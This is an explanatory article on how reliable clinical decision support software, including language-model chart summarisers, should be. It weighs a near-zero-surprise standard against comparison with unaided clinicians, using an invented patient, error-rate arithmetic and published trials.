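# Reliability standards for clinical decision support: drift, hallucination and clinician trust

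## What clinical decision support is and how it can fail

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives a clinician alerts, risk scores, summaries or recommendations about a particular patient. Sutton, Pincock and colleagues (2020), in *An overview of clinical decision support systems*, date its first use to the 1980s. Today it commonly runs inside the electronic health record, a hospital's database of patients' notes, test results, prescriptions and allergies. ONC's *Clinical Decision Support*, a web page from the US government's office for health information technology, uses a broader definition that includes documentation templates, reference materials and tools for patients. The dispute over reliability is mostly about software that gives clinicians information about a particular patient, because its errors can directly affect that patient's treatment.

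### Rules, risk models and language models

Most CDS in use today consists of rules that fire alerts, according to *Generative artificial intelligence in graduate medical education*. Someone at the hospital or the software company writes each rule as a condition and a response. For example, if the record lists a penicillin allergy and a doctor orders a penicillin, the system shows a warning. This rule depends on a value set, a list of codes it treats as equivalent, which here contains all the codes for drugs in the penicillin family. A rule always gives the same answer for the same data.

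A statistical model estimates the probability of an event. Its developers fit a formula to the records of past patients whose outcomes they know, and the formula turns age, heart rate, blood results and other data into a risk score. A common target is sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The hospital picks a threshold, and a score above it triggers a message or moves the patient up a list. ONC found that 71% of non-federal acute care hospitals in the United States used predictive models inside their record systems in 2024, most often to forecast how inpatients would fare.

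Large language models are trained on a vast body of writing to predict which words follow which. They build an answer piece by piece from the clinician's question and whatever part of the record the surrounding software supplies. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) names three such tools already used in hospitals: the chart summariser from Epic, a large vendor of record systems, Stanford's ChatEHR and Penn Medicine's Chart Hero. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Duke University's Scout, which answers questions about a single patient's record, drew 2,635 users and 80,465 requests in eleven months. Unlike rule-based systems, language models can word their answers to identical queries differently, which matters for reliability. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*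 (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) notes that this variation makes it difficult to specify in a trial exactly what the software does.

### One patient's visit

Mrs Hale, an invented patient, is 74. She has diabetes, takes digoxin for her heart and is allergic to penicillin. She arrives at the emergency department feverish and confused, and the doctor on duty has never met her.

Mrs Hale's record runs to several hundred notes, so the doctor asks a language model to summarise it. What the model reads depends on the product. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes an early version of Epic's summariser at UC San Diego Health that worked only from discharge summaries, emergency physicians' notes and clinic notes. Those notes and the answer together had to fit into 8,192 tokens, the short chunks of text that such models process. Scout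 searches more widely, through notes, laboratory results, medications, pathology and imaging notes, and links each claim to the entry behind it. It does not diagnose or recommend treatment, but its answer still shapes what the doctor thinks is wrong with Mrs Hale.

A doctor suspects that his patient has pneumonia and orders amoxicillin, a penicillin. A software rule checks the order against her allergy list and a warning covers the screen, so he picks another antibiotic. When he renews her digoxin, another rule checks her latest potassium result, since low potassium makes digoxin more dangerous. Both checks are among the examples in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices.

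On the ward, a sepsis model begins monitoring Mrs Hale. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) reviews deployments of such models, including Duke's Sepsis Watch, which uses 86 variables to recalculate each patient's risk every five minutes. Rapid response nurses watch a dashboard that shows high-risk patients. Other hospitals send scores to staff as pop-ups, worklists or pages. At three in the morning, Mrs Hale's score crosses the threshold and a nurse comes to her bed.

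When she recovers and is ready to go home, a language model drafts her discharge summary, which tells her family doctor what happened and what to do next. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, clinicians at a Dutch academic hospital compared 292 such summaries with the physicians' own. The total scores did not differ, but the generated summaries were less complete. A last rule reminds the team that her diabetes blood test is due.

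These programs rely only on what people have typed into Mrs Hale's record and when they typed it. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, hospital staff said that clinicians often enter abnormal vital signs after the event, and that wrong allergy entries produce wrong allergy alerts. If a nurse takes Mrs Hale's temperature at two o'clock and records it at four, a model that recalculates every five minutes still gets the reading two hours late.

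### What a flag is worth

Four quantities describe how well an alert or a thresholded score picks out the right patients. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it leaves unflagged. Prevalence is the share of all the patients in question who have the condition. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have, or go on to have, the condition, and it follows from the other three:

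PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The numerator counts the correct flags and the denominator counts all flags. As an example, a hypothetical sepsis tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is run on 1,000 patients in each of two places.

| | Emergency department | General ward |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 100 | 10 |
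| Correct flags | 90 | 9 |
| Patients without sepsis | 900 | 990 |
| False flags | 90 | 99 |
| PPV | 90 of 180, or 50% | 9 of 108, or about 8% |

The same software classifies 900 of the 1,000 patients correctly in both columns. Yet a flag in the emergency department is right half the time, while nurses on the ward answer eleven false alarms for every real case. A vendor who advertises "90% accuracy" has not told either group how often a flag is right. Lowering the threshold would catch more of the sick patients but also cause more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious each kind of error is. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, include this among several conditions they attach to any claim that a model is clinically useful.

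Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which events occur. If a model gives 200 patients a 20% risk of sepsis, about 40 of them should develop it. If 80 do, the model understates the risk by half, even though it may still rank sicker patients above healthier ones. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (2025) cites nine years of data on models for acute kidney injury, in which calibration could worsen over time while the ranking of patients held steady.

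### Four ways the output goes wrong

A hallucination is generated content that the patient record or the medical evidence does not support. For example, a chart summary might list a 2019 stroke that no note mentions. The false sentence has the same tone and grammar as the true ones around it, so a doctor can't identify it from the wording. If the summary includes a citation, the doctor can open it to check the claim. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* reports that published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, which is too wide a range to describe any one product.

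An omission is relevant content that is in the record but missing from the output. For example, Mrs Hale's summary does not mention that she began taking a blood thinner two weeks ago, though every sentence in it may be true. Lin and colleagues explain why omissions are harder to detect than hallucinations. A reviewer can find hallucinations by checking each claim in the summary against the record, but finding omissions requires going through the chart, deciding which facts matter and checking whether the summary covers them, which is most of the work the summary was supposed to save. Omissions also seem to be more common, at least in the 147 chart summaries that Lin and colleagues cite, where clinicians marked 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations.

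Drift is a change in a deployed system's performance over time as patients, practice, data or the software change. FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) lists changes in clinical practice, patient demographics, data inputs and health care infrastructure among the possible causes. If Mrs Hale's hospital replaces a blood analyser with one that reads slightly higher, the sepsis model, fitted to results from the old machine, will overstate risk, and its PPV will fall even though the model hasn't changed. The FDA glossary uses "data drift" only for the shift in inputs, here the higher readings, and not for the extra false alarms that result. Rule-based alerts can also malfunction after a change in clinical recommendations, hospital policy or workflow, as *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* notes.

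Concept mapping means linking a local term, code or phrase to an entry in a standard medical vocabulary. Software needs it because hospitals, laboratories and pharmacies record the same thing in different ways. Suppose the hospital pharmacy starts stocking a tablet that combines a penicillin with a second drug, and gives it a new local code. Nobody links that code to the standard entry for penicillins, so the allergy rule's value set does not include it. When a doctor orders the tablet for Mrs Hale, no warning appears. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, collected nine real malfunctions, including false alerts and missing ones.

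The missing penicillin warning is a silent failure, a fault that produces no error message. The doctor sees the same screen he would see if Mrs Hale had no allergy. People complain when alerts fire too often, but *Agile Acceptance Test–Driven Development of Clinical Decision Support Advisories* reports that alerts that fire too seldom can go unnoticed for long periods.

### Accuracy and predictability

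Accuracy measures how often a system is right, while predictability is how well its user can tell when it will be wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks of many steps. Two agents can have the same success rate even if one fails only on a known type of task and the other fails at random. For example, two chart summarisers might each make a serious error in 5 of every 100 summaries. One makes errors only on patients who arrive from another hospital with scanned paper records, and it shows a notice whenever it meets a scan. The other's errors follow no pattern. Doctors using the first can read the scans themselves and trust the rest of the summaries, but doctors using the second must check all 100 or accept five errors they cannot locate.

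Here, a surprise is an error that the user had no warning of and could not recognise from the output itself. Many errors are not surprises. For example, if a warning appears because someone recorded an allergy by mistake, the screen shows which allergy triggered it and the doctor can ask the patient. The invented stroke, the missing blood thinner and the absent penicillin warning are all surprises, at least to a doctor who does not know Mrs Hale. Her family doctor might spot the invented stroke at once, so whether an error is a surprise depends partly on who is reading.

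A confidence figure can serve as a warning only if it tends to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones. Rabanser and colleagues measure both the calibration and the discrimination of these figures. Calibration here means that answers with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Discrimination is how often the right answer has the higher confidence, across all pairs of one right and one wrong answer. A tool that is right nine times in ten and reports 90% confidence for every patient is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, so its user knows the error rate but cannot tell from the confidence figure which answers to doubt.

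Users also learn from experience when they can depend on a tool, which *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes as building a mental model of the system. A software update can undo that learning even if it makes the tool more accurate. For example, an update might cut errors from ten in a hundred to eight, but if those eight fall among cases the staff had come to regard as safe, the tool becomes less predictable.

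Trust is a clinician's belief that a system is dependable, while reliance is acting on its output. A hurried doctor may rely on a score she does not trust. An override is a clinician's dismissal of an alert or recommendation. Automation bias is accepting a machine's output with less scrutiny than it needs. According to the FDA guidance, this bias increases when a situation demands urgent action.

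"Near-zero surprise" is the expectation that CDS should almost never produce surprises. The phrase does not come from a regulation, and the FDA guidance sets no maximum error rate. The guidance does interpret four criteria for exempting CDS from regulation as a medical device. One reflects a similar concern, requiring that the software be intended to let a clinician independently review the basis for a recommendation.

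Some people think CDS should almost never fail in a way its user could neither foresee nor notice. Others would accept its errors if care with the software is at least as safe as care from clinicians working without it. Still others would set the standard for each task according to the harm an error could do, so a sepsis alarm would have to meet a stricter standard than a reminder about a routine blood test.

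## The case for demanding almost no unexpected failures

The strict standard rests on the idea that the errors most likely to injure patients are the ones nobody notices, since a clinician who notices an error can usually correct it before it reaches the patient. Alsayed (2026), in *When AI Gets it Wrong*, applies this idea to prescribing software. He considers a missed drug interaction more dangerous than a false alarm, because the prescriber takes the lack of a warning to mean the drugs are safe together. He also argues that even a very accurate system can be unsafe if its users do not understand how it fails. His paper supports this reasoning but is not evidence for any particular error rate, because he wrote the test cases and assigned the errors himself.

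Srinivasan (2025), founder of the AI vendor Gyan AI, goes further and wants developers to rebuild medical AI with "zero-hallucination" as a default. A standard of almost no unexpected failures is easier to defend, because a summariser that cannot read a scanned letter still meets it if a notice directs the doctor to the letter.

Clinicians tend to be stricter with software than with people. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* describes an informal 2022 poll of 44 radiology staff, including some secretaries, at a Danish hospital. On average, they would accept mistakes in 11.3% of human reports on knee arthritis but only 6.8% of AI reports. In *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence*, 80.1% of respondents wanted AI for diagnostic decision support to outperform the average specialist. Neither result is close to a demand for zero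 errors, and both surveys asked how often AI may be wrong, not whether anyone would notice the errors. In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, the error rate and the presence of a second reader to check the decision mattered more to patients than whether a human or an AI made it.

### How clinical use differs from drafting, search and coding

Most people know language models from drafting, web search or coding, where they tolerate frequent mistakes. Supporters of the strict standard think this tolerance should not carry over to CDS. Five differences between CDS and these other uses support their view to varying degrees.

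One difference is whether the person who sees the error can recognise it. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft a letter knows what she wants to write and can spot a false sentence. A programmer can run the code, and a failed test often exposes a mistake within seconds. Mrs Hale's doctor asks for a summary because he does not know her history, so he would struggle to notice an invented stroke. Mrs Hale would normally know, but she is confused and never sees the summary. Web search is closer to the clinical case, since people search for things they do not know, though they can usually compare several pages.

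Retrying is also easy in most general uses. A writer who gets a poor draft can ask for another. If the sepsis model misses Mrs Hale at three in the morning, nobody knows to retry, and she loses hours of treatment before a nurse sees that she is worse.

Harm is often harder to undo in medicine than in programming. A programmer can restore yesterday's version of a file, but a hospital cannot take back a dose of penicillin. But this depends on the task. A diabetes test reminder that arrives a week late does little damage, while a coding tool that deletes the only copy of a company's customer records does a great deal.

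The fourth difference is how many people one fault affects in the same way. A tired doctor who forgets to ask about allergies endangers one patient, but when the new penicillin tablet is missing from the value set, every allergic patient in the hospital loses the warning until someone notices. A popular chatbot also repeats its faults and reaches far more people, so this point separates software from individual clinicians more than it separates CDS from other AI. It becomes more pressing as use grows. Pennic (2026), in *AMA Survey*, reports that 81% of US physicians surveyed by the American Medical Association (AMA) use AI in their work, up from 38% in 2023. That figure covers every professional use, including paperwork.

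Finally, the person who answers for a CDS error often neither made it nor is harmed by it. A writer who publishes a chatbot's false claim chose to use the chatbot and takes the blame herself. In a hospital, a vendor builds the software and a manager buys it, but the patient suffers the harm and the doctor may have to explain it to a licensing board. In Public Citizen's 2026 letter, *State Medical Boards Should Oppose AI-Enabled Prescription Renewal Systems*, eleven organisations complain that clinicians remain liable while AI companies try to avoid equivalent accountability. They were writing about software that renews prescriptions largely by itself, which goes beyond CDS, but they also warn that busy clinicians may rubber-stamp its recommendations.

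The first of the five matters most, because a doctor who can see the error can ignore the output before it harms anyone. It is then fairer to hold him responsible for what he does next.

### How small error rates add up

An error rate that sounds low for one sentence can be high for a whole document. The published hallucination rates that *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* collects start at 1.47%, which comes from a study where clinicians checked generated notes sentence by sentence. If each sentence has the same chance *p* of containing a hallucination, and a hallucination in one sentence makes another neither more nor less likely, then the chance that a note of *n* sentences contains at least one is:

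P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.0147 and n = 50, the chance that the note contains at least one hallucination is 1 − 0.9853⁵⁰, or about 52%. Suppose 44% of hallucinations are major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. The chance of a major hallucination in any one sentence is then 0.0147 × 0.44, or about 0.65%, and the chance that the note contains at least one is about 28%.

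| Sentences in the note | At least one hallucination | At least one major hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14% | 6% |
| 50 | 52% | 28% |
| 100 | 77% | 48% |

If a tool makes a major hallucination about once in 155 sentences, a hospital that generates 200 notes of 50 sentences a day would expect about 55 of those notes to contain one. To bring that down to 2 notes a day, or 1 in 100, the hospital would need a tool that makes a major hallucination only about once in 5,000 sentences.

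The assumption that errors are independent is probably wrong. A model that misreads one entry in a chart may write several false sentences based on it, and a long or contradictory chart may cause more errors than a simple one. Clustering doesn't change the average of about 0.74 hallucinations per note (50 × 0.0147), but it concentrates them in fewer notes. If hallucinations always came in threes, only about 25% of notes would contain any. The share of notes with a major hallucination would fall less, to about 20%, because each affected note would have three chances of containing one. If no note ever had more than one hallucination, about 74% of notes would be affected.

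Clustering helps the doctor only if something identifies the affected notes. Otherwise the doctor still has to check every note, and the bad ones are worse than they would be without clustering.

The argument from scale is convincing about how often doctors will face invented content, but it also needs separate evidence about how many patients come to harm. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* covered 100 emergency visits and the older models GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, and its reviewers judged that individual errors had a low potential for harm on average. A low average can still include a few dangerous errors, though, and a hospital that produces thousands of notes a month will eventually encounter them.

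### The cost of checking everything

The usual answer to these numbers is that a doctor reviews the output, but how long that takes depends on whether the doctor knows where to look. Ashoo, a physician who writes about AI in medicine, divides this review into three steps in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (2026).

Suppose that a CDS tool recommends the antibiotic clarithromycin for Mrs Hale's pneumonia and cites two studies and a guideline.

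1. **Source verification.** The doctor checks that the cited works exist and contain what the tool attributes to them. He can do this by following the links.
2. **Interpretation verification.** He checks that the tool has understood the works, including their limits. One of the studies may have excluded patients over 70, for example. He has to read the study to find out.
3. **Summary verification.** He checks that the recommendation follows from all the evidence together and suits this patient. Clarithromycin is a common choice for people who cannot take penicillin, but it can raise the level of digoxin in the blood, and Mrs Hale takes digoxin.

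Every citation in this example could be genuine and every sentence about the studies correct, yet the advice would still be dangerous for her. Asking the tool to explain itself may not help because, as Ashoo points out, the model generates the explanation too, and it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. He also notes that little direct evidence shows how well physicians catch errors in how studies are combined when each citation is accurate.

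Checking a summary of a patient's chart has a similar problem. Suppose reading Mrs Hale's chart takes 20 minutes and reading the summary takes 3. If the doctor also spends 12 minutes comparing each claim with the record, he finishes in 15 minutes and saves 5. But he would still miss the blood thinner that the summary left out. To look for omissions he has to read the chart itself, which brings the total to 23 minutes, 3 more than reading the chart alone. Now suppose the tool makes serious errors only on scanned documents and marks each one. He can read the summary and the scans in perhaps 6 minutes. This second tool might make as many errors as the first, but it saves 14 minutes because the doctor knows where to look for them.

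These times are invented, but clinicians describe the same problem. Ashoo, in *AI's Invisible Error*, complains that validating the answers "takes way more time than it's supposed to be saving me". MDedge reports a study at the UC San Diego School of Medicine in which doctors spent more time replying to patients' messages when they used language models. It also quotes Wael Salloum, chief science officer of the clinical AI company Mendel, who has seen summaries list "no known drug allergies" for patients who had such allergies. He said that constant verification "defeats the purpose" of a summary. Salloum works for a vendor, and Mendel's tests used GPT-4o and Llama-3, which newer models have long surpassed. But each check would take just as long with a lower error rate, even though it would be less likely to find an error.

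Doctors may respond by checking less. Ashoo cites a trial in which junior clinicians missed most of the hallucinations they were shown. A hospital that relies on review for safety may then get neither the safety nor the time savings.

The argument applies best to tools that replace reading, such as chart summarisers. If a doctor forms his own diagnosis first and then asks the software what he might have overlooked, he only has to check the suggestions that are new to him. Ashoo accepts that AI can be useful in this way. An alert is also quick to check, since the doctor can look at the allergy list, but he can only catch a missing alert by doing the same checks as the software himself. Silent failures are therefore a problem more because nothing prompts him to check than because of the effort checking takes.

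Review would take less effort if doctors knew where errors tend to occur. In the study of emergency summaries, the location of errors seemed to depend on their type, and the researchers thought reviewers could use such patterns. If they are right, a vendor could reduce surprises by telling doctors which parts of a summary to check, even before it reduced the number of errors.

### What the Coalition for Health AI asks for

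The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US group whose members include health systems and technology companies, comes close to writing the strict standard down. For CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* for CDS, a working group chose ten metrics by consensus and suggested benchmarks for some of them. Two of these benchmarks deal with hallucinations:

| Metric | Suggested benchmark |
|---|---|
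| Hallucination rate and response time | "near-zero hallucination rates", high factual accuracy and faster responses than human review |
| Agreement with evidence, accuracy of citations and alignment with guidelines | Below 5% hallucinations in "reference-linked outputs", 100% verifiable citations and at least 90% agreement with specialty guidelines |

The two benchmarks are hard to reconcile. A tool with a 4% hallucination rate would meet the benchmark for reference-linked outputs, but few people would call 4% near zero. CHAI gives no number for "near-zero", so a vendor and a hospital could interpret it differently.

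The difference may arise because a doctor can find errors by opening the reference linked to each claim, so a higher rate might be tolerable when an output includes these links. This would fit the idea that visible errors matter less than hidden ones, but CHAI does not give that explanation. Links also help mainly with Ashoo's source verification, and an output with 100% verifiable citations can still recommend clarithromycin to a patient on digoxin.

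It is also unclear what the 5% is a percentage of. If it means that fewer than 5% of answers contain a hallucination, a doctor who asks 20 questions a day would get less than one such answer a day on average. If it means 5% of sentences, a note of 50 sentences would have a 92% chance of containing at least one hallucination, again assuming that errors are independent. The 1.47% rate, which affects about half of such notes, would easily meet the benchmark. A hospital therefore has to choose the unit before using this benchmark.

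Six of the ten metrics have no specific benchmark, including all three under "Safety and Reliability", which cover expert review of the answers, overrides for safety reasons, and tests with confusing or hostile inputs. CHAI's suggestions show that a professional group considers near-zero hallucination a reasonable aim. But they do little to help a hospital decide whether a particular product has met it, and they set no limit on omissions or silent failures.

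### The doctor answers for the software

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) advises the US state boards that license doctors and can revoke their licences. In *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), FSMB says the physician is "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and should be accountable for any harm. Doctors should be ready to give a reason for following the software's recommendation, and should document their reason for departing from it. Following the advice without a reason may fall short of the standard of care even if the patient does well. Even when a model is too complex to explain step by step, FSMB expects the doctor to offer a reasonable interpretation of how it reached its output.

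Supporters of the strict standard can use this to argue from fairness. Suppose Mrs Hale's doctor withholds a drug because the summary lists a stroke she never had. He had no warning of the error and could not recognise it from the text, yet he has to answer for the decision. If the boards hold him responsible for everything the software produces, he needs software whose failures he can detect.

FSMB itself does not draw that conclusion. It sets no maximum error rate in its policy and proposes that scrutiny of the doctor should increase with the risk of the tool. Another option is to change who is responsible for failures instead of changing the reliability standard. Muoio (2026), in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*, reports that the AMA has proposed a framework for sharing responsibility among different parties when clinical AI fails. Medical Economics (2025) describes focus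 groups with 18 surgeons from the United States and the European Union, who generally accepted that final responsibility was theirs, though some called for shared accountability when a surgeon had followed the AI's instructions properly. Sharing liability would be fairer to the doctor, but it would protect Mrs Hale only if it also gave the vendor a reason to prevent the error.

The 2024 policy is still in place, and FSMB lists it alongside public policies adopted in May 2026. That same month, FSMB (2026) announced a workgroup to assess the policy and draft new recommendations, focusing particularly on AI that works with little or no direct physician supervision. *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI* (Landi, 2026) reported on December 8 that FSMB was pushing for stricter oversight of tools that deliver medical services, such as diagnosing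 a condition or renewing a prescription. State boards would still have to adopt these recommendations. They are aimed at autonomous tools, so the 2024 policy remains the relevant one for software that advises a doctor.

FSMB's policies are guidance, but state boards can attach penalties to similar rules. The New Mexico Medical Board's *AI Policy* (2025), which cites the FSMB policy, allows sanctions ranging from a letter of concern to the loss of a licence. The board decides case by case whether a doctor used AI appropriately, so doctors cannot know in advance how it would treat an error that nobody could have seen.

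### Laboratory tests and colleagues fail too

One objection is that nothing else in medicine meets this standard. Laboratory tests give wrong results, monitors raise false alarms and experienced colleagues miss diagnoses. Hospitals could not operate if they refused every source of information that sometimes fails.

Supporters reply that clinicians know how these sources fail. For example, red blood cells that burst in a sample tube release potassium and falsely raise the measured level. Laboratories check for this and flag affected samples, and a doctor who sees an unexpectedly high reading can order another test. Similarly, a senior doctor learns which decisions a new trainee finds difficult and can ask how sure the trainee is. Laboratories and trainees are far from perfect, but the doctor has a good idea of when to double-check their work.

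AI can fail on cases that people find easy, which makes it harder for doctors to predict its errors from what they know about human ones. The 2022 study *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists* compared an AI system with 26 radiologists on the same X-rays. The system misread 14 of the 148 X-rays that more than 90% of the radiologists read correctly. One was a normal X-ray of a child's shoulder, in which the system reported a fracture that none of the 26 radiologists saw. A doctor who assumed that the system would struggle only with difficult images would not have expected this error.

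The same results show that AI errors can have patterns. Ten of the 14 errors were on X-rays of bones and joints, so a hospital could have told its staff to take extra care with those. Another error was a missed case of Paget's disease, a bone disorder that the developers had not trained the system to identify. Users would have known about that gap if they had been given a list of the conditions the system covered.

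The reply also makes older tools sound more predictable than they are. Some blood tests for heart damage can read falsely low in people who take large doses of the vitamin biotin, and no one can tell from the printed number. A doctor who has not heard of the problem is as unprepared for that error as for an invented stroke. Laboratories can now warn about it because people investigated false results and published what they found.

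That kind of learning takes time, which frequent software updates may not allow. A hospital could run each new version of a chart summariser on a fixed set of charts before release and tell doctors where it made errors. The software would then be more like a laboratory test with known faults, and its error rate would not need to be near zero.

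## The case for comparing AI with unaided clinicians

When a hospital rejects an imperfect chart summariser, the doctor on duty still has to piece together Mrs Hale's history. He skims a few of her several hundred notes and may miss the blood thinner himself. Without the sepsis model, nobody checks on her at three in the morning, and she waits until the next routine check.

People who reject the strict standard compare the software with unaided clinicians, and would use it if patients do better with it overall. They argue that demanding near perfection also harms patients, because clinicians working without a useful tool will make errors it would have prevented. This harm is easy to overlook because incident reports don't attribute it to a hospital's decision not to buy the software.

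### How often clinicians err on their own

Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Report Highlights Public Health Impact of Serious Harms From Diagnostic Error* (2023) estimates that diagnostic error kills or permanently disables 795,000 Americans a year, 371,000 of whom die. The researchers took the 15 diseases that cause the most harm and multiplied the number of new cases of each by the share of patients who experience an error or harm. They then extrapolated to all dangerous diseases, and about half of the total comes from this extrapolation. Earlier estimates ranged from 40,000 to 4 million.

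A direct count suggests that errors are about as common. In *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, Marx, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed the records of 347 people admitted to internal medicine wards at five Swiss hospitals and found at least one diagnostic error in 52 of them (15%). Errors harmed 43 patients, including five who suffered major harm (death, permanent disability or a threat to life). OECD's *The economics of diagnostic safety* estimates that up to 15% of diagnoses are inaccurate, delayed or wrong.

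In 40 of the 52 Swiss cases, the doctors failed to consider the correct diagnosis or considered it late. Like a missing alert, this kind of error gives no warning, because a doctor who has not thought of a disease cannot tell anyone that he has overlooked it. Supporters of the comparison can fairly say that ordinary care also produces many unexpected errors.

Doctors' notes also contain mistakes. Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care Notes*, surveyed patients who had access to the notes from their clinic visits. One in five who had read a note reported a mistake, and 40% of those patients considered it serious. Some of the worst were wrong diagnoses, wrong medications and notes about a different patient. Only 22% of the patients answered the survey, and those who had found a mistake may have been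 more willing to respond.

These baselines are uncertain. On their first reading, the two Swiss reviewers agreed on an error in only 18 patients, and most of the other errors came from cases they had rated differently before discussing them. Error rates also vary widely between diseases. The average from Johns Hopkins Medicine is 11.1%, but clinicians miss 1.5% of heart attacks and 62% of spinal abscesses. A tool that missed 5% of heart attacks would beat that average but do worse than the doctors it was advising. A fair comparison therefore needs to test the tool and clinicians on the same task and the same kind of patient.

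### Discharge summaries by doctors and by models

*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) reports such a comparison from the University of California, San Francisco. Researchers randomly chose 100 hospital stays of three to six days and had GPT-4 Turbo write the narrative part of each discharge summary from the patient's notes. Twenty-two physicians then rated these narratives and the ones doctors had written at the time, without knowing which was which.

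| Average per narrative | Physician | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (1 to 5, higher is better) | 3.77 | 3.67 |
| Errors of all kinds | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| Omissions | 0.86 | 1.75 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Hallucinations | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Potential for harm (0 to 7, lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.84 |

The differences in quality and in hallucinations were small enough to be due to chance. Physicians wrote unsupported statements about as often as the model did. This is the most useful result for the comparison view, since people tend to think of hallucination as a fault of machines. But some of the physicians' "hallucinations" may have been true. Doctors know things about their patients that never reached the notes, and reviewers who checked only the notes would have counted these as invented.

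The model made about 60% more errors than the physicians, mostly by leaving things out, and its narratives had more potential for harm. Individual errors were equally serious on average, and six of the model's errors could have caused permanent harm, compared with five of the physicians'. If the standard is how well unaided physicians do, a hospital should not have sent out these narratives unedited. Hospitals would normally have a doctor edit the draft, though, and the UCSF researchers did not compare edited drafts with summaries that doctors wrote from scratch. They did the analysis in July 2024, and newer models have long since overtaken the one they used.

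epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) describes a later Stanford pilot of MedAgentBrief in daily use. The tool uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to draft an account of the hospital stay, refine it, check it for hallucinations and link each statement to its source note. Eleven hospital physicians received new drafts every night for ten weeks and could use, edit or ignore them. They used the text in 57% of 384 discharges.

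The physicians gave detailed feedback on 100 summaries. They found omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in 2, and judged that 88 had no potential for harm even without editing. They rated one as likely to cause moderate harm, but according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, two independent investigators later decided it posed no risk.

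A hospital could explain the causes of many omissions to its staff. Some events happened after the overnight draft, and some laboratory and pathology results were stored outside the notes the tool read. Doctors can learn to add these themselves. Other omissions were details that the model had not identified as important, and doctors cannot know in advance which details those will be.

Average burnout scores fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4, below the usual cut-off of 1.33 for clinically significant burnout. However, scores rose for two of the ten physicians who answered, and three reported a higher mental load. Two thirds felt that the tool saved them time, and nearly a third estimated that it saved more than 15 minutes per summary, but the records showed no significant saving.

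The pilot only partly supports the comparison view, because it had no control group and nobody rated the physicians' own summaries in the same way. The physicians had also chosen to use 88 of the 100 summaries they rated. They rated only 12 of the 165 they had left unused, and the worst drafts may have been among the unused ones.

Reduced workload also counts when AI is compared with unaided clinicians. The introduction to *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* (2026) notes that even a modestly accurate tool can be worth having if it eases workload, saves resources or widens access to care. Stanford made this trade-off with ChatEHR. In *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) estimate first-year savings of $6 million, although the tool's summaries averaged 0.73 hallucinations each.

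### Trials in working clinics

The best evidence comparing clinicians with and without an AI tool comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya. Clinical officers, who study for three years and then complete a supervised year, see most of its patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the clinician's notes to GPT-4o each time she finishes a section. The tool then shows a green tick, a yellow bell that she may open, or a red warning that she must acknowledge before continuing.

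In early 2025 Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits, and 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 of them without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, which is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. These figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and treatment errors in about 57% without it and 49% with it.

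AI Consult would fail any strict standard. The raters found a treatment error in 34% of the visits where its last verdict on treatment was green, counting visits where the clinician could not see the verdict, so a clinician who took green as an all-clear would often have been wrong. Yet the case for comparing the tool with unaided clinicians is most persuasive here, because Korom and colleagues estimate that it would prevent about 22,000 diagnostic errors a year across Penda's 400,000 visits. If they are right, Penda's patients would have about 1,800 more diagnostic errors for each month that Penda waited for a more reliable version.

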